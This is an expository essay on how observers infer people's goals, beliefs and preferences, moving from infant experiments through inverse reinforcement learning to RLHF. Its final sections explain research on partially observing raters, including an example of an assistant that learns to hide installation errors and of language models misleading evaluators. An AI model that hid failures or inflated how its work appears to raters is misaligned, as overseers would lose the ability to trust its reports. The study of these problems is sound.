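In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-olds would copy what an adult did or what the adult was trying to do. Forty children, in four groups of ten, saw five objects made for the study, such as a dumbbell that came apart and a box with a button to push with a stick.

One group watched the adult succeed with each object, and a second watched him try three times and fail. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell, then the other. The stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He said nothing about failing and didn't look disappointed. Two control groups saw neither the finished act nor an attempt at it. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

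Children who had seen an adult only fail went on to perform the acts the adult had intended. The misses surrounded the target, much like the two throws at the striped wall, but the children seem to have used this pattern only when they took it to come from someone with a goal. In Meltzoff's second experiment, a mechanical device traced the same movements as the adult's hand, and the children who watched it did not produce the intended acts. This counts against the explanation that the children worked out the goal from the movements alone.

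In these demonstrations, the adult knew what the objects did and lacked only the skill to operate them. The experiment therefore shows that toddlers can recognize what someone is trying to do when the attempt fails, but not that they can tell whether the failure came from clumsiness or a false belief.

A failed attempt can also leave the goal unclear. Someone who struggles with a box may want to open that box or to get the toy inside. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) reports four experiments with 136 children. In the main one, a character failed to open a box containing a toy while two others watched. The toys then changed places, so opening the original box no longer gave access to the original toy, and the two onlookers opened different boxes. Infants of 8 months and toddlers of 15 months distinguished between the onlookers,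 in ways that Woo connects to their developing understanding of means and ends.

### Is it me or the toy?

A person can fail because of something about themselves or something about the world. Gweon and Schulz (2011), in *16-month-olds rationally infer causes of failed actions*, studied how 83 infants decided between these explanations when they could not make a toy work. Infants who blamed themselves should hand the toy to a parent, while those who blamed the toy should try to get another, by pointing at a red toy out of reach or pulling the cloth it sat on.

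In the first experiment, a researcher pressed a button on a green toy, which played music. She then gave the infant either the same green toy or a yellow one. In the second experiment, every infant received the green toy after seeing it work twice and fail twice, but the pattern of successes varied. The toy never worked for the infant. The table shows what the infants did first.

| What the infant had seen | Turned to parent | Went for another toy |
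|---|---|---|
| Green toy worked; infant got the green toy | 64% | 36% |
| Green toy worked; infant got the yellow toy | 21% | 79% |
| One adult succeeded twice and failed twice | 32% | 68% |
| Two adults each succeeded once and failed once | 29% | 71% |
| One adult succeeded twice, another failed twice | 68% | 32% |

The last three rows are the most informative, because the toy worked equally often in each. A made-up example shows why it matters who succeeded and who failed. Suppose two explanations start out equally likely. In the first, the toy works half the time for anybody. In the second, half of all people have the knack, and the toy works 95 per cent of the time for them and 5 per cent for everyone else. If one adult succeeds twice and another fails twice, the probability of the second explanation rises from 0.5 to 0.77. If each adult succeeds once and fails once, it falls to 0.03.

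The second experiment also answers two objections to the first. Infants who received the yellow toy might have been keener to have another one, and those who turned to a parent might have thought the toy was broken and wanted it fixed. Neither idea explains why infants holding the same toy behaved differently depending on who had failed with it.

The infants were judging their own failures, but an observer can apply the same comparisons to someone else. A person who cannot open a door that everyone else opens probably lacks the key or the strength. If nobody can open it, the observer learns little about the person from their failure. Neither comparison shows whether the person wanted to go in.

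The right explanation may also be missing from the list. *Is it me or the world?* (Gweon and Schulz, 2010) describes the mechanism used in a nearly identical first experiment. The button on the green toy did nothing. The music came from a hidden switch underneath, which worked when the toy lay on a hard surface, and the researchers had covered the infant's tray with soft felt. Neither the infants' technique nor the toy was at fault, but the infants had seen nothing that could have led them to suspect the tray.

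### Effort as evidence of desire

The effort an action takes affects what it reveals about a person's wants. Someone who refuses a favour that would take an hour may still care quite a lot, while someone who refuses one that would take a minute probably cares very little. If a person helps whenever their concern exceeds the effort required, measured on the same scale, refusing a favour that takes 5 units of effort shows only that their concern is at most 5, while refusing one that takes 1 unit shows that it is at most 1.

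Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a *naive utility calculus*. In *Not So Innocent* (2015), they showed toddlers two characters who could both operate a toy, one more easily than the other. When both refused to help, the toddlers judged the less competent one to be nicer but still preferred the more competent one. They seem to have understood that when something is difficult, not doing it is weak evidence of not wanting to. Infants may start weighing effort against reward before they can walk, according to research reported in Popular Science's *Babies understand that getting what you want in life means putting in the effort*.

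This reasoning requires the observer to know how hard the action is for that person. An observer who doesn't know that someone has a bad back will take their refusal to lift a box as unwillingness.

### When children start to infer false beliefs

In *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012) turned the food-truck task into a cartoon for children. A hungry bunny points at a tree with three fruits and says it wants "that one", but it isn't clear which. It knocks all three down. One lands in front of the bunny and two roll behind a wall, where one falls off the edge of the scene. In the most revealing version, the bunny passes the nearby fruit, looks behind the wall, sees the fruit that is still there, and comes back to eat the first one. Like the student who hoped for the Mexican truck, the bunny was probably looking for the one that was gone.

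The final sample had 103 children aged 3 to 6 and 54 adults. Each saw one of three versions of the cartoon and said which fruit the bunny liked most and least. In the version where the bunny turned back, the older participants were, the more often they named the missing fruit as the favourite (p = 0.029). Most of the 3- and 4-year-olds named the fruit the bunny ate.

Richardson and colleagues compared the answers with three models. The simplest assumes that the bunny likes best whatever it eats. Another accounts for the effort of walking but assumes that the bunny knows where everything is. The full model also accounts for the bunny's uncertainty about what is behind the wall. The table shows the correlation between each model and each age group's answers.

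| Model | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Desires and effort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Desires, effort and beliefs | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The trend across ages is clearer than the difference between the models. For adults, adding beliefs raised the correlation only from 0.92 to 0.94, probably because the models largely agree about the two simpler versions of the cartoon. Each correlation is also based on only 18 values.

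The youngest children may be unable to infer a belief and a desire together. Richardson and colleagues also suggest that these children may not expect people to take efficient routes, and so see nothing to explain in a detour, or may find it hard to look past the fruit the bunny ends up eating. An observer with any of these limits would make the same error as one who assumes everybody knows the facts.

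### Surprise and disappointment

A person's reaction to an outcome is often more informative than the action that led to it. If someone opens a cupboard and looks surprised to find it empty, they expected something to be there. A golfer whose ball lands in the pond for the fifth time that day may be disappointed but is unlikely to be surprised. Surprise suggests a false belief, and disappointment suggests the person wanted something else. Someone who is neither surprised nor disappointed probably got what they wanted.

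Such reactions are evidence of what a person believed. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone acted on a false belief. A mistaken person looks surprised at the result 80 per cent of the time, and a person who knew what would happen looks surprised 5 per cent of the time. If the person looks surprised, the probability of a false belief rises to 64 per cent by Bayes' rule.

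Young children use other people's emotional reactions to learn their tastes. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997, *Early Reasoning About Desires*) had an experimenter taste two foods in front of 14- and 18-month-olds, showing disgust at one and pleasure at the other. The children then had to predict which food she would want. The 18-month-olds gave her the one she had enjoyed, but the 14-month-olds gave her whichever they liked themselves, which is a crude version of Lewis's principle of charity.

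*Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu and colleagues, 2018) studied whether adults could infer both beliefs and desires from someone's reactions. The adults could infer what the person wanted throughout. When the person was only watching events, the adults needed to see reactions to both the expected outcome and the actual one to infer what the person had believed. A disappointed face alone doesn't show whether the person expected a better outcome, because people are also disappointed by bad news they expected.

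Reactions help only if the person finds out what happened. Someone who takes a useless drug and recovers anyway will look pleased and never discover the mistake.

### Watching the same person in two situations

An observer who cannot read a person's face may still be able to change their situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when this is enough to recover a reward function. Their starting point is a person who makes softmax choices in one environment. With the noise parameter set to 1, every reward that fits the person's policy has the form

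r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s) is the long-run value of being in state s. Cao and colleagues prove that, as in reward shaping, the observer can choose any values V and still reproduce the behaviour exactly. One environment therefore leaves one free number for each state.

Now suppose the observer also sees the person in a second environment, where the same actions lead to different places. The reward is the same in both, so the two versions of the formula must agree:

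log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

Each action in each state gives one such equation, and each state has two unknown values. The task with four states and two actions therefore has eight equations and eight unknowns. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if no change to V₁ can be offset by a change to V₂, apart from adding constants. In that case, at most one reward fits both sets of behaviour, up to a constant added to every reward, which changes no choices.

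Suppose, for example, that the commuter takes a bus to catch a train, and the observer knows that walking to the office is worth 6 in total and being stranded at a depot is worth 0. The commuter normally takes the bus on 98 per cent of mornings. Under softmax choice, the bus ride and being at the station are therefore worth 10 together. When the bus goes to the depot instead, the commuter takes it on only 0.2 per cent of mornings, so the ride is worth 0 and being at the station is worth 10. If the commuter had still taken it on 73 per cent of mornings, the ride would have been worth 7 and being at the station 3.

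The second environment has to differ enough from the first. If the bus went to the depot on only one morning in 20, at random, the commuter who cares about the station would take it 97.1 per cent of the time and the one who enjoys the ride would take it 97.9 per cent of the time, so an observer would need thousands of mornings to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, small errors in the estimated policy can become large errors in the reward when the equations nearly repeat one another.

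Behaviour cannot reveal preferences about things the person has no influence over, whatever the environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this negative result, along with an exact condition for two environments to identify the reward. The commuter may love sunshine, but if nothing they do affects the weather, adding a bonus for sunny days to their reward changes none of their choices. Rawat and Rust also report a more hopeful result from the same work, that enough variety among the observed environments can guarantee correct predictions in a new one, even when the reward is not fully identified.

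Cao and colleagues show that observing a person in one environment, without a second for comparison, may be enough if the person's rewards stay the same as a deadline approaches and the observer knows what the final state is worth. At the last step there is little future left to plan for, so choices mostly reveal immediate wants, while earlier choices also reveal what the person wants to reach. The person must be able to reach every state, and their actions must differ enough in how long they lead the person to spend in each state. For example, if each move always has the same result, the person can stay in the starting state, and every state is within five moves of it, a deadline six moves away is enough.

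An experimenter can also design the environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the experimenter chooses the next environment in which to watch the agent, as a researcher might rearrange a maze. The paper covers experimenters who can build any environment and those who face restrictions. It assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly, and Cao and colleagues point out that this leaves the reward's scale unknown.

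### What the theorem takes for granted

Cao and colleagues assume that the person makes softmax choices and that the observer knows the discount factor, the noise parameter and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. None of these assumptions follows from the equations, and each one leaves out an explanation that the observer might need.

Suppose the commuter hasn't yet heard that the bus now goes to the depot, and still takes it on 98 per cent of mornings. An observer who uses the real route calculates that the commuter values the ride at 10 and reaching the station at nothing. The change of route was supposed to separate means from ends, but it also left the commuter with a false belief about where the bus goes. Cao and colleagues suggest estimating the transition probabilities from what happens after each action, which makes the observer's error more likely because those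 records show where the bus went rather than where the commuter expected it to go.

A change in the noise parameter misleads the observer in a different way. If the parameter falls in the second environment, perhaps because the new route is confusing, the observer will mistake the extra errors for weaker preferences, as with the tired person at the drinks machine.

Assuming a fixed form of choice also makes the theorem compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's. Assuming softmax choice rules out the anti-greedy planner, which adding a second environment could not do.

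With four states and three actions, there are twelve equations for eight unknowns, so a wrong assumption will often leave no reward that fits both environments. When the equations have no solution, the observer learns that an assumption is wrong, but not whether the person was misinformed, careless or in a different mood.

### Asking people what they believe

When choices reflect both beliefs and preferences, one solution is to ask people what they believe. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that economists should collect people's expectations as probabilities and combine them with data on choices, instead of assuming that everyone has rational expectations. Asking would make it easy to tell apart the two neighbours who take umbrellas, because one would put the chance of rain at 50 per cent and the other at 20.

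The answers have to be accurate, though. The pilot in the landing game thinks waiting gives a 0.95 chance of a safe landing, and the choices show that U(1 − p) = 0.2, where U is the value of landing safely. The table shows what an observer would infer from different answers.

| Stated chance of a safe landing | Inferred value of landing safely |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.95 (true belief) | 4 |
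| 0.99 | 20 |

People often round probabilities to the nearest 5 or 10 per cent, and some say 50 per cent when they have no idea. A pilot who rounds a 95 per cent chance of not crashing down to 90 per cent doubles the stated chance of a crash, and so will appear to care half as much about crashing. Paying people for accurate answers encourages them to think harder, but the payment is a bet on the event, which brings back Baccelli's problem that money may be worth more to the person in one state than in another.

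Even when people answer honestly and precisely, the belief they report may not be the one they acted on. A *Lunar Lander* player who knows the real physics but plans with a simpler version would answer a question about gravity correctly and keep crashing. Asking about a belief can also change it. For example, someone asked how likely a drug is to work may start to doubt that it will.

Asking people about their beliefs requires too many answers in longer tasks. Even the small task with four states and two actions involves 24 separate beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that it isn't clear how to specify what readers of serial fiction expect from the next chapter, which makes it hard to ask them.

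### A robot that asks about what was left out

Someone teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright every time, but pass a laptop at varying distances. They may not mind how close the cup comes to the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the coffee. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) designed a method for robots to look for such ambiguities and ask about them.

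They describe the probability that a person demonstrates a path τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures a feature of the path (such as its distance from the laptop), θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how reliably they attended to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. It compares this with the variation produced by simulated people who either attended to the feature or ignored it, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says what it is unsure about, such as how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns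 the reward, it gives the new demonstrations much more weight than the original ones on the neglected features.

In simulations, people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five more. The robot recovered the reward better when it asked about the features it had identified than when it asked about random ones, although the advantage depended on which features were missing. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good in other respects also tended to stay low.

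Merker and colleagues then tested the request on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The table shows the average change in the reward recovered, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test paths.

| Request | Change in reward |
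|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The differences between naming the feature and the other requests were statistically significant, but the comparison was biased towards naming the feature, because the robot gave the new demonstrations extra weight on the neglected feature only in that condition. Without that weighting, naming the feature gave −0.017, no better than the rest. When every condition used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing what the person had been attending to, rather than from better demonstrations.

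When the robot's request named a feature, people mostly reported concentrating on that feature, and their paths varied more in other respects. When they watched the robot's behaviour instead, they often misjudged which feature was the problem. But naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the effort people reported. Five of the 12 people preferred it, and five preferred watching the robot.

The study could not test whether the method separates neglect from indifference, because the researchers had told all the participants to keep away from the laptop. Someone who didn't care about the laptop might still keep the cup well clear of it once the robot had mentioned it. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether a feature matters, and requesting demonstrations only if it does. The method also relies on variation, so, like Grollman and Billard's robot, it would miss a consistent error,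 such as always passing ten centimetres too close to the laptop.

### Five tests

Suppose a patient keeps missing a daily tablet. They may forget, think the tablets don't work, be unable to open the bottle, or prefer to go without because of the side effects. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies and the patient responds honestly.

| Test | Forgets | Thinks the tablets don't work | Can't open the bottle | Prefers to go without |
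|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat: watch for a month | Misses some days | Misses every day | Misses every day | Misses every day |
| Inform: show that the tablets work | Still misses some days | Starts taking them | No change | No change |
| Assist: supply an easier bottle | Still misses some days | No change | Starts taking them | No change |
| Change the stakes: the illness becomes more dangerous | Forgets less often | No change | Tries harder, still fails | Starts if the danger outweighs the side effects |
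| Ask: "Do you want to take them?" | "Yes" | "No, they're useless" | "Yes, but I can't open the bottle" | "No, they make me feel ill" |

Only the last row separates all four explanations, and it depends entirely on what the patient says. The other rows help by ruling explanations out, and "no change" can have more than one cause.

A patient may hear the information and not be persuaded by it. Suppose they think there is a 5 per cent chance that the tablets work, and that a doctor would recommend them 90 per cent of the time if they worked and 80 per cent of the time if they didn't. After the doctor recommends the tablets, the patient's estimate rises only to 5.6 per cent. They keep missing the tablets, and an observer who assumes that they believed the doctor will conclude that they prefer not to take them. Asking what the patient now believes would help, as would information from someone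 they trust more.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A patient who dislikes the tablets may start taking them after the doctor's explanation because they don't want to seem difficult. It then looks as if the explanation corrected a false belief, although the patient believed all along that the tablets worked.

Tests that work for a single obstacle can fail when there are two. If the patient thinks the tablets are useless and also can't open the bottle, neither information nor a new bottle will help unless the patient gets both at once. An observer who withdraws one before trying the other will find no effect from either, and may conclude that the patient doesn't want to get better.

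Help can also make inability hard to tell apart from weak desire. Suppose opening the old bottle causes pain that the patient rates at 3, and the tablet is worth 2 to them, so they leave it. If a new bottle reduces the pain to 1, they take the tablet. They could have opened the old bottle, and would have if they had cared more. The change therefore shows that effort mattered to them, but not whether they were unable or unwilling.

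Finally, people misreport, often because one explanation is less embarrassing than another. A patient who would rather not take their tablets may say they forgot. If 95 per cent of patients who forget say so, and 40 per cent of unwilling patients say the same, hearing "I forgot" raises the probability that the patient forgot from 0.5 to only 0.70. Watching for a month can expose an unwilling patient who never takes the tablets, since someone who forgets half the time would almost never miss 30 days in a row. It won't expose one who skips them only on some days and says they forgot each time.

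## What happens when the observer's model of the person is wrong

A doctor who assumes that patients miss tablets only because they forget may predict quite well how many a patient will miss, but still send useless reminders to one who skips them to avoid the side effects. Every method so far relies on a model of how people turn wants into actions. No such model is exactly right, so the practical question is how much its errors distort the inferred preferences.

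### Good predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts behaviour on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right on all 100, but a small mistake about how the task serves the goal could leave it right on fewer than 99.

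Bayes' rule can favour the wrong model too. Suppose the enjoyment model gives the action on each of the 99 boring days a probability of 0.99, and the action on day 100 a probability of 0.01. The whole record then has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01 = 0.0037 under that model. The goal model slightly underestimates the person's persistence and gives each of the 100 actions a probability of 0.94, so the record has a probability of 0.94¹⁰⁰ = 0.0021. An observer who started at even odds would put the probability of the enjoyment model at 0.64.

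One objection is that the way people work usually shows what the work is for. A student preparing for an exam, for example, skips the topics that won't come up. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but point out that crude models have outperformed realistic ones before. For years, the best programs for predicting the next word in a sentence ignored grammatical structure and used only the preceding words.

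They also simulated someone who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day. The observer knows that the work has a utility of −1 and wants to infer how much the person values finishing. After six days of waiting, an observer who assumes softmax choice is very confident that finishing isn't worth the work to the person. When the person writes the paper on the ninth day, the estimate returns almost to where it began, because the observer now treats all the behaviour as noise. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the paper doesn't matter to the person.

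The records that are easiest to collect make such errors more likely. Websites mostly have short snapshots of many people, or long records of what one person does online. Those records might show a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam or the job that the reading led to. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an observer might wrongly infer from the records that they like resetting them.

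### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of the person still let an observer with unlimited data infer a correct reward. They count an inferred reward as correct if it has the same best plans as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all plans in the same order.

An observer who assumes softmax choice will still infer the correct best plans as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other, and takes every action occasionally. Someone who is careful in the morning and careless at night meets this condition. Under the stricter standard, the observer can be wrong only about the noise parameter, and even that error can mislead an observer with little data.

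If the observer assumes that a tea drinker always chooses perfectly, then after even one mistaken button press in a thousand, the observer would have to conclude that the person likes both drinks equally.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what the person's actions do. In 2024, Skalse and Abate showed that even small errors of these kinds can lead to dissimilar plans, although they had presumed in 2022 that the plans would be similar.

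### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Suppose someone can stop at the gym on the way home. Going straight home is worth 0. The exercise is worth −1, and the feeling it brings one step later is worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. We can work out this value from the person's softmax choices.

An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 looks for values of exercise, e, and the feeling afterwards, f, that satisfy e + 0.91f = 0.8. One solution, e = −1.02 and f = 2, is nearly right. Another, e = −88.38 and f = 98, fits the behaviour equally well. But a helper who adopts the second solution and plans with the person's real discount factor, 0.9, will value the gym visit at −88.38 + 0.9 × 98 = −0.18 and advise the person to skip it.

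This is reward shaping again. The discount factor determines the rate at which value can move between the exercise and the feeling. When the amounts moved are large, a tiny error in that rate is enough to reverse the advice.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all plans the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that wherever actions affect what happens next, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

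The same limit applies to errors about what actions do. In an example adapted from theirs, someone walks on slippery ground, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal. An observer who thinks the ground is dry infers that moving straight to the right is worth 1. This observer thinks such a step never goes diagonally, so the behaviour doesn't restrict what diagonal moves could be worth. If the observer happens to value them at −5 each, a step to the right on the real ground is worth (1 − 5 − 5)/3 = −3 on average.

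An observer who misses a false belief makes the same kind of error, because the observer is wrong about where the person expects each step to lead. Errors about ability can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that misjudging which options a person has can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

A further theorem covers small errors in the observed behaviour itself, and its result is less serious than it sounds. Suppose someone values tea at 100.01 and coffee at 100. With a noise parameter of 1, they choose tea 50.25 per cent of the time. If the values were swapped, they would choose it 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer whose estimate is off by half a percentage point could therefore get the preference backwards, and a helper relying on that estimate would bring the wrong drink. The person would lose only 0.01, which is less serious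 than the bad advice about the gym. The measure still counts this as the largest possible error because it compares the loss with the most that the person could have lost, which was also 0.01.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also start with a bad case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their observer infers whichever reward makes the recorded actions most likely. Suppose people set a shower dial anywhere from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot), and those who like cold showers are 1,000 times more likely than the observer expects to choose a setting within a band one millionth wide around 0.9. The band is so narrow that their overall behaviour barely differs from the observer's model. But if the one recorded setting falls inside the band, the observer will infer a taste for hot showers, although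 someone who likes cold showers was far more likely to choose it.

Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk can exist for any record of actions on a continuous scale, however close the observer's model is to the truth. They doubt it would matter much in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data fall. In the shower example, someone who likes cold showers would land in the band at most about once in a thousand showers.

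Their main result limits the error for better-behaved models. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ the inferred one, then on average over possible records

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π*, π̃)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the observer's model π̃ predicts the person's actions than a perfect model π* would, when both use the true reward. The constant c measures how sharply a model's fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting reward.

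We can see why this holds when there is plenty of data. Under the observer's model, the inferred reward fits the behaviour at least as well as the true reward does, but no better than a perfect model would. So the two rewards differ in fit by at most the divergence. If the fit drops steeply on both sides of the best reward, two rewards that fit almost equally well must be close together.

The condition that provides c is called *strong log-concavity*. It rules out an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple grid task that breaks the condition, in which moving up is the best choice when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition can fail in this way even though it seems natural, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves.

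They show that the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias when the person is short-sighted or has false beliefs about what actions do. But with the settings of their grid experiments (five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98), the limit is 100,000 times the error in the person's beliefs about transitions. A limit that loose guarantees little in practice, so the case for optimism depends mainly on the experiments.

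In three grids, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or cared too little about the future. Small errors in the observer's model led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The same was true in a version of *Lunar Lander*, where the observer inferred the landing pad's position by watching pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing the game, trained a program to imitate them, and treated the imitation as the true person. As they moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. But each intermediate model was a mixture that already included part of the imitation, so real improvements to a model of human behaviour may not help as steadily.

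### How both results can be true

In each of these experiments the observer had to find only one number. Suppose the observer of the gym-goer already knows that exercise is worth −1 and needs only the value of the feeling afterwards, f. With the wrong discount factor of 0.91, the equation becomes −1 + 0.91f = 0.8, so f is 1.98 instead of 2. The same wrong discount factor could reverse the advice when there were two unknowns, but here it changes the estimate of f by only about 1 per cent.

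Strong log-concavity cannot hold where different rewards lead to the same behaviour, because the fit doesn't get worse between them. The theorem of Hong and colleagues therefore doesn't cover these cases, which the proofs about discount factors and transitions rely on. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems are of this kind, and that nobody has shown when people's behaviour meets the theorem's condition.

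Their theorems describe the worst case, however. An observer who thinks it absurd to value a trip to the gym at 98 will prefer the solution close to −1 and 2, and will give good advice. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards in advance could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them. How far we can trust an inferred preference depends on how accurate the model of the person is and what the observer already knows about the reward.

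### Biases that reveal more

A person's bias can help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer understands the bias. In *Human irrationality*, a driver who looks far ahead merges the same way whether or not they like driving fast, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed.

As a made-up example, suppose overtaking makes a driver miss an exit. The driver loses 2 points of utility from the effort of overtaking and 10 from missing the exit. Going faster gains some drivers 1 point and others 3. A driver who thinks about the exit never overtakes, so the observer learns nothing about their taste for speed. A driver who doesn't think that far ahead overtakes if speed is worth 3 points and stays put if it is worth 1, so the observer learns which kind of driver this is.

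An observer who wrongly assumes that the second driver was thinking about the exit would conclude that the driver values speed at more than 12. A helper who acted on that conclusion would be more dangerous than one who had never watched the driver.

The paper tests eight kinds of bias in 20 random environments, with 64 possible rewards in each. An observer who knew the bias exactly inferred the reward from simulated behaviour. With the longest records, the observer inferred the reward more accurately under seven of the eight biases than under perfect choice. The exception was excessive sensitivity to losses combined with a dulled response to large rewards. The two most helpful biases were false beliefs about what actions do. In one, the simulated people thought good results were more likely than they were, and in the other they thought results were closer to random than they were.

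This comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder. Treating biased people as rational but noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. But an observer who assumed the right kind of bias, with only roughly the right strength, still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This is a good reason to model biases even when nobody can measure them precisely.

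### Rating what you think happened

Developers of AI systems face these problems when they train on people's ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of attempts by a system. A program infers a reward from their choices, and developers then train the system to pursue that reward. They usually model the rater as making a softmax choice based on the true values of the two attempts.

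But a rater who sees only part of what the system did can judge only what they believe happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* puts this belief into the softmax formula:

P(prefers o to o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here o and o′ are what the rater sees of the two attempts, G is the true value of an attempt, and β is the noise parameter. The expected values use the rater's own beliefs about what happened in each attempt, given what the rater saw.

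The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The values in the table are made up. When the log contains no message, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it never tried to install the software.

| What happens | True value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
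| Installation works | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Installation fails, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −0.6 |
| Assistant doesn't try | 0 | Nothing | −0.6 |

Suppose half of all attempts work. An assistant that shows its errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, and the rater values it correctly. An assistant that hides them is worth 0, but the rater values it at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7. Training on these ratings will teach the assistant to hide errors. With these values, it will keep doing so unless the rater thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that an empty log means a hidden failure.

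The paper calls this *deceptive inflation*. The system looks better than the best honest one because raters overestimate it more, and the definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A suspicious rater causes a different problem, *overjustification*. If the log normally shows nothing after a success, and the rater takes this to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant will learn to print long reports that the rater would rather not read. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

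If what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, a system that gets the best ratings but isn't truly the best must show at least one of these faults relative to one that is truly the best but not top-rated. There is evidence of the first fault outside such toy examples. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people into overrating answers and programs that the people had too little time or expertise to check.

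### Working back from the rater's beliefs

A program that knew the rater's beliefs could correct for them, up to a point. In the example, it would read the rating of an empty log as

0.1h + 0.9n = −0.6

where h is the value of a hidden failure and n the value of not trying. If the program also knows that not trying is worth 0, it finds that h is −6 and stops rewarding hidden errors. Otherwise h = 3 and n = −1 fit the rating just as well, and the program might learn that a hidden failure is a good thing.

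*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes exactly how much ambiguity of this kind remains when the rater's beliefs are known. In some tasks, the only ambiguity left is a constant that doesn't affect any decision. In four cases tested with simulated raters, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck because the ratings didn't determine the answer.

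The paper also proves that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred values, provided that the data would determine those values if the observer had the beliefs right. The bound for well-behaved models of choice has the same condition.

A more basic difficulty is that the theory gives the rater a probability for every possible history of the computer, which no real person has. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the general properties of an attempt that a rater cares about. The true value of an attempt and the rater's judgement of it use the same values R for the features, but different amounts of each:

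true value = Σ (amount present) × R, rating = Σ (amount the rater believes is present) × R

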